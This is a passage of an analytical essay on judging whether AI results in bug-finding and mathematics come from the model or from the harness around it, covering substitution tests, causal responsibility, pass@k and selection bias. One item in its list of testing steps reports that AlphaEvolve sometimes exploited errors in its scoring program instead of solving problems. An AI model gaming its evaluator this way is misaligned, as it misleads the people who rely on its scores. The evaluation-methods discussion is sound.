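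Semgrep also scored answers more strictly than Fort. Its top grade for the FreeBSD bug required a particular numerical detail that no answer included, although Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in every function-only attempt. Fort would probably have counted those answers as successes. But Semgrep overstates how much Fort's hints gave away when it describes them as enough to find the bugs reliably, since seven of Fort's eight models failed to recover the OpenBSD bug fully even with the hints.

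Neither experiment put another model into Anthropic's harness. Semgrep did not run Mythos in its own harness either, so it is unclear whether Mythos would have passed the whole-file test. Eight failures are also compatible with a true success rate as high as 37% per attempt (the top of the 95% interval), and Anthropic made about a thousand attempts across OpenBSD.

Carlini and colleagues report a more direct substitution on other software. They ran Mythos and two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and graded the worst crash on a five-level severity scale. The older models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one at the third. Mythos caused 595 at the two mildest levels and reached the most severe level on ten targets, which neither older model did on any target. However, every model had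 the same number of attempts, and a comparison at equal cost would have given the cheaper models more.

### False alarms and AISLE's scanner

Fort's original test on the FreeBSD bug contained no safe code, so a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would also have scored 8 out of 8. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave seven of the models the repaired function, and they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 19 attempts. GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. The models had described the actual flaw in the original code, so they were not just guessing, but most of them did not recognize that the repair had removed it.

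AISLE responded to the objection about isolated code by building a scanner that narrows the search itself. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a pipeline in which a cheap model writes a briefing on every file, uses it to look for bugs, and then reviews each suspected bug several times. Six models found the FreeBSD bug in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it. On the repaired file, they correctly did not report that bug in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b went from three false alarms in three attempts to none, which suggests that the review stages helped, although the input and prompts had also changed. Fort counted only false alarms about the known bug, not every mistaken report on the file.

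A scanner that reads every file would process the relevant file the same way in a full scan, so testing it on that file alone is less unfair than it looks. But the test leaves out the false alarms from all the other files. When Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code, hundreds of suspected bugs remained after its own review. AISLE used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones and found several real bugs. Those assistants may have been much stronger than the scanner's cheap model, in which case a strong model was still doing part of the work when the results were checked.

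clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun of AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with two open models. Both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD bug at first, but a second run found it. False alarms were the larger problem, because the scanner passed so many that the real report was hard to pick out.

Narrowing the search automatically can help stronger public models too. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a planning step divided files into chunks and an agent examined each chunk, with access to the rest of the code. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts, whereas it had failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. The two companies scored answers differently, but the difference in results suggests that a harness can do much of the narrowing even when nobody specifies where the bug is. The result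 doesn't show that a small model could find the bug with the same harness. Fort reports no rediscovery of the OpenBSD bug with the scanner, and expects it to miss most of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's main system had found.

Fort later pointed to that main system's record. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities credited to AISLE and three to Anthropic. For OpenSSL's April 2026 release, it counts five credited to AISLE and one to Anthropic. These discoveries are good evidence that other systems can find serious bugs, but they are not a substitution test, because the companies found mostly different bugs with unknown amounts of effort, and AISLE's system includes specially adapted models.

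All these companies also have something to sell. Anthropic benefits if buyers credit the model, and AISLE benefits if they credit the system around it. Semgrep concluded that filtering code with fixed rules before calling a model works better than submitting whole files, and this approach is close to its own business. Its later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, includes a Semgrep product and scores Mythos differently from the other models. These interests are a reason to check the prompts and scoring rules, which matter more here than the companies' headlines.

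Mozilla found about twelve times as many security bugs in Firefox with Mythos as with Opus 4.6, but the increase can't be credited to the model alone because the harness and the version of Firefox also changed. The news report *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150* contrasts that total with the 22 security bugs Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 148. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* describes how Mozilla began with small experiments using Opus 4.6 and then built a much larger pipeline.

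### How to run a fair substitution

A fair test has to control what each model knows, what it can spend and how mistakes count. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give both models the same starting information, and write down everything that came from knowing the answer. This includes the choice of file, hints about the type of bug, examples in the prompt and programs written by the stronger model. If possible, use unpublished problems, because a model released later may have learned the answer in training.

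2. Run both models in the full harness and in a minimal one. The strong model's runs confirm that the test can reproduce the original result, and the minimal harness shows whether the full one made up for the weaker model.

3. Set equal budgets in money or tokens, including failed attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) recommends the token version in its title. An equal number of attempts answers a different question when one model costs far more per attempt.

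4. Repeat every configuration. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

5. Include cases with nothing to find, and check a random sample of positive reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 Mythos findings, or 90.8%, but another 21,119 had no outside review. If Anthropic sent the most convincing reports first, the rate for the rest could be lower.

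6. Check for loopholes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited errors in the scoring program instead of solving the problem, and a weaker model's apparent success could come from the same source.

7. Allow some retuning for the weaker model, on separate problems and with a fixed limit on time. Report the scores before and after. Fort found that GPT-5.4-nano could spot an old bug in FreeBSD but could not reliably produce correctly formatted output, so AISLE had to write extra software to read its answers. Without that software, a formatting problem would have looked like an inability to find bugs.

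False alarms can change the conclusion of an equal-budget test. Suppose each model gets $2,000 of computing. The strong model finds five real bugs and reports one false one, while the weak model finds four real bugs and reports 200 false ones. The computing cost per real bug is similar, at $400 and $500. If an expert charges $100 to check each report, the full cost is $2,600 for the strong model and $22,400 for the weak one, or $520 and $5,600 per real bug. An automatic checker that rejected false reports cheaply would remove most of this difference. Carlini and colleagues had such a checker for memory errors, a program that detects them as the software runs, but AISLE's simple scanner never ran the code.

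## Asking whether one particular result needed the harness

A harness that raises a benchmark score by 20 points may still have been unnecessary for finding the one proof or bug that made the news. Lawyers examine single cases by asking whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the suspected cause. To apply this test to an AI discovery, an investigator keeps the same model, problem and budget, replaces the harness with a minimal one, and checks whether the system still makes the discovery. Replacing the model with a weaker one instead tests whether the discovery needed the stronger model.

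### When the but-for test gives the wrong answer

The but-for test fails when a result has more than one sufficient cause, which is called overdetermination. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. Changing any single vote would have made no difference, so by the but-for test none of the eleven voters caused the victory. The same thing can happen in a harness when a test runner and a code reviewer catch the same bugs. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit under the but-for test.

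Pre-emption is a different problem, in which one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so the but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw wasn't a cause. Similarly, suppose an agent's search tool finds a key lemma in an old paper, and the model uses it to finish a proof. Without the tool, the model would have derived the lemma itself in an hour and still finished the proof. A rerun without the tool would therefore succeed whether or not the tool had contributed to the original run. Only the log of the original run shows that the tool supplied the lemma.

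Chockler and Halpern handle both cases by counting how many other things would have to change before the factor in question became decisive. If the smallest such number is N, the factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, it is 1 for each voter on the winning side. Each of the two checkers gets 1/2, and with three checkers each would get 1/3. Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. These numbers are not shares of the credit, since those in the 11–0 election add up to almost 2.

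Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how much detail the investigator records. Billy counts as a cause as well if the description includes only who threw a rock, but not if it also includes whose rock hit. For a harness, this means keeping logs of which component supplied each step. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the approach with lawyers' NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both checkers would count as causes under that test.

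### The probability that the harness was necessary

A degree of responsibility assumes that the investigator knows exactly how the outcome depends on each factor. With language models this is rarely true, because the same agent can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. A more suitable measure is the probability of necessity (PN):

PN = probability that the run would have failed without the harness, given that it had the harness and succeeded

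Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the harness. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much success rates alone can establish. Suppose an experimenter decides at random which runs get the harness, and the success rates are p₁ with it and p₀ without it. If p₁ is at least as large as p₀, then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀) / p₁

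For p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.3, the lower bound is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The upper formula gives 0.7/0.6, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1. The harness was necessary for between half and all of the successes.

To see why the range is so wide, suppose we knew how each of 100 runs would turn out with the harness and without it. Sixty would succeed with it, and 30 would succeed without it. If those 30 are all among the 60, the harness was necessary for half of the 60 successes. If they are all among the 40 runs that fail with the harness, it was necessary for all 60. The success rates are the same in both cases, so running more trials would measure them more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range.

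The lower bound is exact if the harness never turns a success into a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. Many harnesses probably violate it. Switching to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points, and a slow harness can run out of time on a problem that the model would have solved alone. The lower bound is still useful without monotonicity because it exceeds one half whenever the harness more than doubles the success rate, and Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as their threshold for legal responsibility.

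*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) offers conditional independence as an alternative to monotonicity, and warns that either assumption may fail in practice. For repeated runs on a single problem, independence seems fairly reasonable, because luck in a run with the harness is unrelated to luck in a run without it. PN is then 1 − p₀, or 0.7 in the example. Across a mixture of problems the assumption fails, since a problem that is easy with the harness is usually easier without it too.

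An investigator who wants to know whether one discovery needed the harness should therefore rerun that problem several times without it. Ten failures in ten runs would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. The investigator also has to specify how many attempts are allowed, because a harness that was necessary to succeed on the first try may not have been necessary to succeed within a week. With a 30% chance per attempt, for example, five independent attempts without the harness would produce at least one success 83% of the time.

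### Aletheia and a plainer agent

Google DeepMind ran a but-for test on its mathematics agent, Aletheia. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with three parts: a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for errors and a reviser that repairs them. The process repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. Aletheia can also search the web. The team ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. Human experts accepted 13 of its answers as correct solutions to the intended problems.

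The researchers then gave the same 13 prompts to Gemini Deep Think, a plainer agent that explores several ideas in parallel. Both agents used the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 and used almost exactly twice as much computing per problem on average.

| What Aletheia had done | Problems | Deep Think also solved |
|---|---|---|
| Found a new solution to all or part of the problem | 4 | 3 |
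| Found a solution that turned out to exist already | 4 | 4 |
| Identified a published solution | 5 | 1 |

By a simple count, Aletheia's harness was necessary for 5 of the 13 results, or 38%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 68%. The table suggests that it mattered mainly for finding existing work. Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems where Aletheia had produced its own argument, but only one of the five where it had found someone else's. This split calls for caution because it involves so few problems and was not part of the original comparison, but it fits Feng and colleagues' description of Aletheia as an agent that relies heavily on searching and browsing the literature.

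They also tested Deep Think on Aletheia's contributions to five research papers. The two agents used similar amounts of computing in total. Deep Think reproduced three of the five contributions, but two of those successes were not clear-cut. For one paper, it derived a satisfactory bound that was weaker than Aletheia's. For another, the original exchange had been too messy to repeat exactly, though Deep Think "essentially succeeded".

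Deep Think's failures are more informative. It failed on all three prompts used for a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia had generated all the mathematics in that paper without human intervention. On a paper about networks in which neighbouring points repel each other, Deep Think solved the first prompt but failed on the second, which was far more important. The evidence that Aletheia's harness was necessary is strongest for these two results, although a few failed prompts can't rule out success on a later attempt.

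### The bias from testing only the winner's successes

The Erdős comparison used only problems that Aletheia had already solved, so Aletheia was guaranteed a perfect score. This makes Deep Think look worse even if the two systems are equally good.

Suppose two systems each solve a random 30% of 100 problems. If an investigator gives the second system only the 30 problems that the first solved, it will solve about 9 of them and look much worse than the first. Starting from the second system's successes would make the first look just as bad.

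Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. Suppose both systems have a 90% chance of solving each of 20 easy problems and a 15% chance of solving each of 80 hard ones. Each still solves 30 on average. The expected number that both solve is

20 × 0.9² + 80 × 0.15² = 18

An equally good rival would therefore reproduce about 18 of the winner's 30 successes, or 60%. Deep Think reproduced 62% of Aletheia's, so the Erdős results are compatible with the two agents being equally good, given the amounts of computing they used. A set of 30 olympiad-style problems chosen in advance provides better evidence for Aletheia's harness. Aletheia scored 93% on these and beat Deep Think at every level of computing the researchers tried with the same base model.

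Aletheia's results show how much two runs can differ. In February 2026 Google DeepMind ran it twice on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Both runs used the same harness but different base models. Run A solved problems 2, 5, 9 and 10. Run B solved 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10, although two of the seven experts consulted on problem 8 did not rate that solution correct.

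Run B therefore solved three of the four problems that run A solved, and run A solved three of the five that run B solved. Whichever run the investigator started from, the other would look worse. Both runs submitted answers to the same six problems and none to the other four, so all the differences came from the quality of the answers. Run B misinterpreted problem 5, while run A's solution to problem 7 had a critical flaw and its solution to problem 8 was inadequate. Some of these differences may be due to the change of model and some to luck.

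The simplest correction is to rerun the original system too. If Aletheia solved 12 of its 13 problems again and Deep Think solved 8, the difference would be good evidence that the harness helped. If Aletheia solved only 8 on its second try, there would be no difference to attribute to the harness. The investigator should also include problems that the original system failed, since the plainer agent might solve some of them. Choosing the problems before either system has tried them would be better still.

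### Research problems can be used only once

Feng and colleagues describe research problems as effectively "single use", which limits what reruns can show. Once a solution is on the internet, an agent with web access can look it up, and later models may have learned it in training. If a plain model solves the problem afterwards, that doesn't show the harness was unnecessary, because the model may have had help that the original system lacked.

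This may have slightly affected the Erdős comparison. Other groups independently solved four of the 13 problems after Aletheia's run but before the paper came out. Deep Think solved all four of these but only four of the other nine, probably because the problems other groups had solved were easier. Using the same base model rules out newer training data as an explanation, but any control run with web access should exclude pages published since the original discovery.

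Running the control before publishing is safer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how mathematicians sought a new, purely algebraic proof of a result in geometry, which would also give another proof of the Hartshorne conjecture. They first tried GPT-6 Astra Pro through its web interface and got no solution, even after many rounds of mathematical guidance. Pharos, a harness running GPT-6 Astra, then solved the problem without human help in 19 hours and 57 minutes. In another run, with expert hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes.

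This is quite strong evidence that a conversation with the model was not enough. Pharos succeeded twice, and the people using the web interface had given the model more guidance than Pharos received in its unaided run. The comparison doesn't show whether a particular feature of Pharos mattered or just the amount of work it did. Pharos verified 273 intermediate facts, only four of which appear in the final proof. Running plain GPT-6 Astra many times, at the same total cost, would have been a useful third condition.

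Open problems are another source of tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and requires solutions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models in one published harness, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Because the harness was fixed, the experiment compares models. Somebody could compare harnesses on the same problems, but with so few successes, only a very large improvement would show up.

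### Unpublished problems in First Proof

Problems with known but unpublished solutions avoid most of these difficulties. Experts can check each answer against the solution, no system can find the solution online, and several systems can try the problems before anyone releases the solutions.

First Proof's organisers released the first batch of problems, which Aletheia attempted, to the public and published the solutions about a week later. They had already found in internal tests that GPT-5.2 Pro could solve problems 9 and 10 without a specialised harness, so at least two of the six problems that Aletheia solved across its runs did not require one. But the entries were hard to compare because participants ran their own systems and at least one entry involved human guidance.

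The organisers ran the whole second batch themselves in May and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four systems each had 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human help. Two or three expert referees then graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

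| System | Main model | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness gives the cleanest comparison because it used only GPT-5.5 Pro. It cost 41 times as much as the plain model and passed exactly the same five problems, so none of those five results needed the harness. It changed the quality of some failed solutions, but not consistently for the better. Referees thought its attempt at problem 8 was closer to a proof than the plain model's, but its attempt at problem 10 was further away.

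ProofCouncil passed problems 3 and 5, which the plain model failed. It uses one copy of a model to write a proof and another to criticise it, and it can consult a "council" of other models or run computer algebra. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, found that the council contributed useful ideas on both problems, including a correct direction from Claude Opus on problem 3. The advantage therefore can't be credited to the harness alone, because some of the help came from other models.

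Problem 6 also affects the comparison, because ProofCouncil submitted nothing after errors in OpenAI's service exceeded its timeout. Schmitt and colleagues exclude the problem and report 6 of 9 for ProofCouncil against 4 of 9 for the plain model. Excluding it is reasonable for judging mathematical ability, especially since the plain model's answer came from a separate retry. A buyer might still want to count the failure, because a harness is supposed to recover from such errors. Even without problem 6, the two-problem difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5 by an exact test on the problems where the two systems differed).

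A test at equal cost would have been more informative. ProofCouncil spent $712 on problem 3 and $313 on problem 5, while the plain model spent $16 and $11. The same money would have paid for about 44 plain attempts at problem 3 and 28 at problem 5. Someone would then have had to pick out a correct proof, and the record of ProofCouncil's critic shows that this is difficult to automate. The critic rejected every version of the solution to problem 3, though the referees accepted the solution, and it approved a solution to problem 8 that they rejected. On problem 10, the original critic accepted incomplete proofs seven times, but a new critic with no memory of earlier drafts rejected them all.

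The organisers' choice of problems also introduces a bias. They had tested candidates on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of those models solved any of the ten finally used. Selecting problems that a model has failed makes a harness built on that model look better, since the plain model might solve some of them on a second try. Momus, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed problem 7, but every other system passed it too, so this is weak evidence that the harness was necessary. Technical faults also disrupted the Momus run. The organisers did not screen the problems with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which makes the comparison between that model and the UCLA harness fairer.

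The third batch, in October 2026, used ten new problems and stronger models. Referees could give negative marks for wrong answers, which favored systems that reported when they had no solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems for $1,888, while a single query per problem to GPT-6 Astra solved 7 for $36. ProofCouncil also provided adequate citations in 7 solutions, compared with 4 for Astra alone.

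The totals alone limit how often ProofCouncil could have made the difference. ProofCouncil failed only one problem, so it must have solved at least six of the seven that Astra solved alone. Astra alone therefore failed two or three of the nine that ProofCouncil solved. Tian and Pearl's formulas give the same range, 0.22 to 0.33, which is much narrower than in the earlier example because Astra alone solved so many problems. Both figures are very uncertain as estimates for other problems.

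Other systems in the third batch did worse than the single query. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for mathematics, MerLean passed four problems, Anthropic's Siege three and Humanize none. Siege and Humanize used other models, but First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's two base models. Astra alone must therefore have solved at least three problems that MerLean did not. MerLean's harness may have turned successes into failures, which would violate monotonicity, but the second model or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

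The survey warns that the third-batch results do not isolate the effect of a harness, because the systems also differed in their models and tools. Their budgets differed even more, with ProofCouncil's run costing as much as 52 single-query runs through all ten problems. A fairer control would spend the same $1,888 on repeated attempts by the same mix of models, with a simple program to choose among the answers. If that control also solved nine problems, ProofCouncil's advantage would come from its choice of models and its larger budget, and its critics and councils would have been unnecessary.

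## Counting attempts and selection

Repeated attempts can turn a rare success into a reported one without any improvement in the model or the harness. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. The published solution would look the same whether the system found it on the first attempt or the five-hundredth.

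The calculation applies to repeated attempts at one problem, and it can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many problems. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 1%, but 500 attempts at every problem would not raise it.

### At least one success, or success every time

Benchmarks report the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k. Running exactly k attempts gives only a yes or a no for each problem, so experimenters often run a larger number, n, and count the successes, c. The estimate is then

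pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 4 of 10 attempts. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts, and C(6, 3) = 20 of them contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. The estimate is unbiased because each choice of three is a fair sample of three attempts. The simpler formula gives 78% when applied to the observed rate of 40%, and its estimates are too low on average. For a whole benchmark, the experimenter calculates pass@k for each problem and averages the results.

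The chance that all k attempts succeed, sometimes written pass^k, is estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k). For the same agent this is 4/120, or 3%. This is the figure that matters to a company that wants an agent to handle every customer's refund correctly, whereas a mathematician who needs only one proof and can recognise it cares about the 83% chance of at least one success.

Both estimates assume that the experimenter fixed n in advance. People looking for a discovery usually stop at the first success, which makes the success rate look too high. If the true rate is 1%, one divided by the number of attempts averages 4.7% over many of these searches. The experimenter can remove this bias by running a fixed number of further attempts and leaving the discovery itself out of the count.

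### Who recognises the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only if someone or something can pick out a successful attempt. If the earlier system with a 1% success rate makes 500 attempts and returns one at random, the answer is right 1% of the time. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones would accept about 5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random from those would be right about 17% of the time. To reach 90%, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 900.

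Credit for the final result depends on who or what chooses among the attempts. An automatic verifier is part of the harness, and the cost of running it belongs in the budget. If an expert reads the attempts and chooses the best, some of the credit goes to human work. A benchmark's answer key can also be used to choose, but nobody has one for a new problem. When the key is used, pass@k is an upper limit on what the system could deliver with those k attempts, and the system will usually deliver less with a real verifier.

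OpenAI entered the first batch of First Proof in February 2026 with an internal model that attempted all ten problems. For some problems, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff also suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and they used several versions of the model while it was still in training. OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct but later concluded that it was wrong, so the people choosing made mistakes too. Five out of ten fairly describes what the model and staff produced together, but it can't be compared with another model's score from one unaided attempt per problem.

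### From 700 Erdős problems to four new results

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps from 700 Erdős problems to Aletheia's 13 correct answers. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians judged 12 of these too ambiguous to grade. Of the remaining 200, they found fundamental flaws in 137 and judged 63 technically correct.

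Only 13 of the 63 solutions answered the question Erdős meant to ask. In the other 50, Aletheia solved a misreading of the problem or a flawed version of it, often one with a trivial solution. A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught these errors by itself, because it tests whether a proof establishes the statement as written.

Five of the 13 seemed to be new solutions to all or part of a problem. The count was nine until the team and outside experts found more of the answers in the literature. The team's later paper on Aletheia lists four new solutions and one more rediscovery.

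The success rate depends on which of these numbers goes on top and which goes underneath:

| Out of | Technically correct (63) | Meaningfully correct (13) | New, first count (5) | New, later count (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 problems tried | 9.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 212 answers the verifier passed | 29.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 200 gradable answers | 31.5% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 63 technically correct answers | – | 20.6% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
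| 13 meaningfully correct answers | – | – | 38.5% | 30.8% |

The top row is useful to someone planning to run the same system on a similar list, who can expect about two useful answers per hundred problems. The second and third rows are for the mathematicians who have to read the answers the verifier passes. They show that about two thirds of the gradable answers were fundamentally flawed, so the verifier's approval was weak evidence.

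The top row may understate what the model can do, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some could have been correct. Feng and colleagues did not have enough experts to read everything, but grading a random sample of the rejected answers would show roughly how many were correct. If a sample of 50 contained no correct answers, the true rate among the rejected answers could still be as high as 7%, or about 35 answers. The first human graders may also have rejected a few correct answers. Most of them were not specialists in the relevant field, and they worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts.

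### OpenAI's counts in August and October 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by an early version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per result. That is a low price for problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

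OpenAI described the ten solved problems as "a selection" and did not say how many it had tried. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that the number of failures was missing, but took the $2,000 to be the price of each result. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming that the company tried other major problems without success, and adds that a fair price would include the cost of the failed attempts.

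The full cost per success is

(cost of successful attempts + cost of failed attempts) / number of successes

In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), Persiflage (the mathematician Frank Calegari) reports a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems. Calegari says the rumour is within the expected range but doesn't know how reliable its source is. If it is right, and each failure cost as much as each success ($200), the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 per result. The true figure could be higher, since a failed search often runs until it hits its limit while a successful one can stop early. Even $10,000 would be cheap for a result of this quality. The calculation matters more for someone deciding whether to spend $200 on their own problem, who might expect a solution but would probably get nothing.

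Selection also complicates a follow-up test. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable had solved five of them within a day, thezvi reports. This is good evidence that those five did not require Astra, but it doesn't show that Fable would solve half of OpenAI's original list, because the test used only problems that Astra had already solved. thezvi argues that OpenAI should have run its own control by giving its existing Sol model the same problems and a similar budget.

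OpenAI did publish the number of problems attempted for its next release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that in October 2026 the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups. Each group corresponds to a problem on which the model made progress, so the success rate is 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. Dividing manuscripts by problems would give 18%, but that isn't a success rate because many problems have more than one manuscript.

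The 9.3% includes partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are fully solved, or about 234 problems, 5.9% of the list. The model solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, too few to change these rates much.

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that heavy retrying explains little of the success, although it isn't a count of attempts. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost the same, including them brings the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with any progress and about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. OpenAI says its theorem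 about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing.

The 1.9% from the Erdős study, the rumoured 2% from August and the 9.3% from October can't be read as a trend, because the three lists differ in difficulty and the October figure counts partial progress on any problem. A fixed list avoids this. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* offers its curated set of open problems as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, so that researchers can follow successive models on the same problems.

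### The best of ten harnesses

Developers select among harnesses as well as among answers. They might try ten prompts or ten combinations of tools and report only the highest score. Suppose all ten configurations are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. That is roughly the standard error from a single attempt at each of 280 tasks when the true score is near 50%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, above the true value.

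| Configurations tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 |

An improvement of 4.6 points over a baseline measured once could therefore come entirely from trying ten versions and reporting the best. The overstatement is smaller when all the versions run on the same tasks, because they share some of the error. For example, an unusually easy set of tasks raises every version's score, so it doesn't favor any one of them. If shared error accounts for three quarters of the variance, the overstatement for ten versions falls to about 2.3 points.

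The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and measure it on another, because rerunning it on the original tasks would keep any advantage specific to them.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) used separate tasks of this kind. Each model wrote a harness for the games in ARC-AGI-3 and then revised it twice, using feedback from five development games. The researchers tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 others from which the model had received no feedback. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built three harnesses independently, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for completed levels, with less credit if the agent needed more actions than people did.

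After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the unseen games runs from −1.44 to +7.35, so the result is compatible with no average improvement. The difference between the two gains is 5.62 points, with an interval of 1.78 to 9.77, so the gain on the development games very probably overstates the improvement. These figures use the second revision whatever it scored, so the difference can't come from picking the luckiest version. More likely, the models made changes that suited the five games they had seen.

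Selection by score helped. When Lehmann and Vahdati took whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the development games, the gain on unseen games was 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68), and the number of harnesses that got worse fell from 12 of 27 to 5. A noisy score can be a sensible way to choose a harness, but a developer still needs new tasks to find out how good that harness is. However, Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results on the unseen games, which is another kind of selection, and they say it still needs testing on new data.

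They also evaluated one finished harness ten times on the 20 unseen games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. With that much noise, the best of three equally good versions would look about 3.4 points better than it was. Lehmann and Vahdati cite similar evidence from HarnessOpt-Bench, where the best validation score during a search was usually higher than the chosen harness's test score.

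### Equal budgets

A harness that makes ten attempts and keeps the best should beat a plain model that makes one. The experimenter needs an equal-budget comparison to find out whether the harness uses its attempts well. Each system gets the same total budget for a problem, which covers failed attempts, retries inside the harness and choosing among the answers.

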